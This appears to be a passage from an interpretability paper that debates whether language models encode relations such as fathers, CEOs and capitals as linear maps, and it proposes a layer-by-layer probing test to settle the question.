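One could argue that models represent nearly everything linearly and that low scores come from poor measurements. Better tests have found linear representations in some cases where earlier tests failed, such as tense in Llama and the colours of Othello pieces. Models also need not use nonlinear codes to save space, since *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that the number of features a model can store and still read linearly grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Training also seems to favour linear structure. Marconato and colleagues observe that plots of hidden states and unembeddings often show parallel differences, even though distortions could hide them without affecting any prediction.

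But measurement error does not explain why the maps for fathers and CEOs do relatively poorly across models and fitting methods. The hypothesis also becomes impossible to refute if its defenders can choose a new layer, wording or feature after every failure. A fairer test would make these choices using some relations and then apply them unchanged to others.

The opposing view is that models use several kinds of mechanism and linear maps describe only some of them. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists studies that found directions for sentiment and truthfulness, circles for days and months, spirals for numbers, and no linear representation for relations whose facts are rare, such as companies and their CEOs. They conclude that the hypothesis holds for some combinations of model, layer, feature and data but not others, and that no one can yet explain which. A single relation may also involve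 more than one mechanism. For example, GPT-J seems to predict some fathers' names from a surname. On this view, finding a linear map for capitals is no reason to expect one for fathers.

However, different mechanisms can produce the same kind of representation. A model might retrieve a country's capital early and a person's father late, but represent both as directions once retrieved. The patchwork idea is also compatible with any set of scores unless it predicts which relations will have linear maps. The entity lens provides such a prediction, but its accuracy varies widely between models.

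A model scores tokens with dot products, so every answer it gives is linearly readable by the last layer, and the two views differ about earlier layers. One could test them by training affine and nonlinear probes at each layer to read the father's name from the last token of the question, then checking the probes on new people. If both kinds of probe began to succeed at the same layer, the model would probably be retrieving the name late and storing it linearly as soon as it was retrieved. If the nonlinear probe succeeded several layers earlier, the name would have been present in those earlier layers in a form that no relation map could read.
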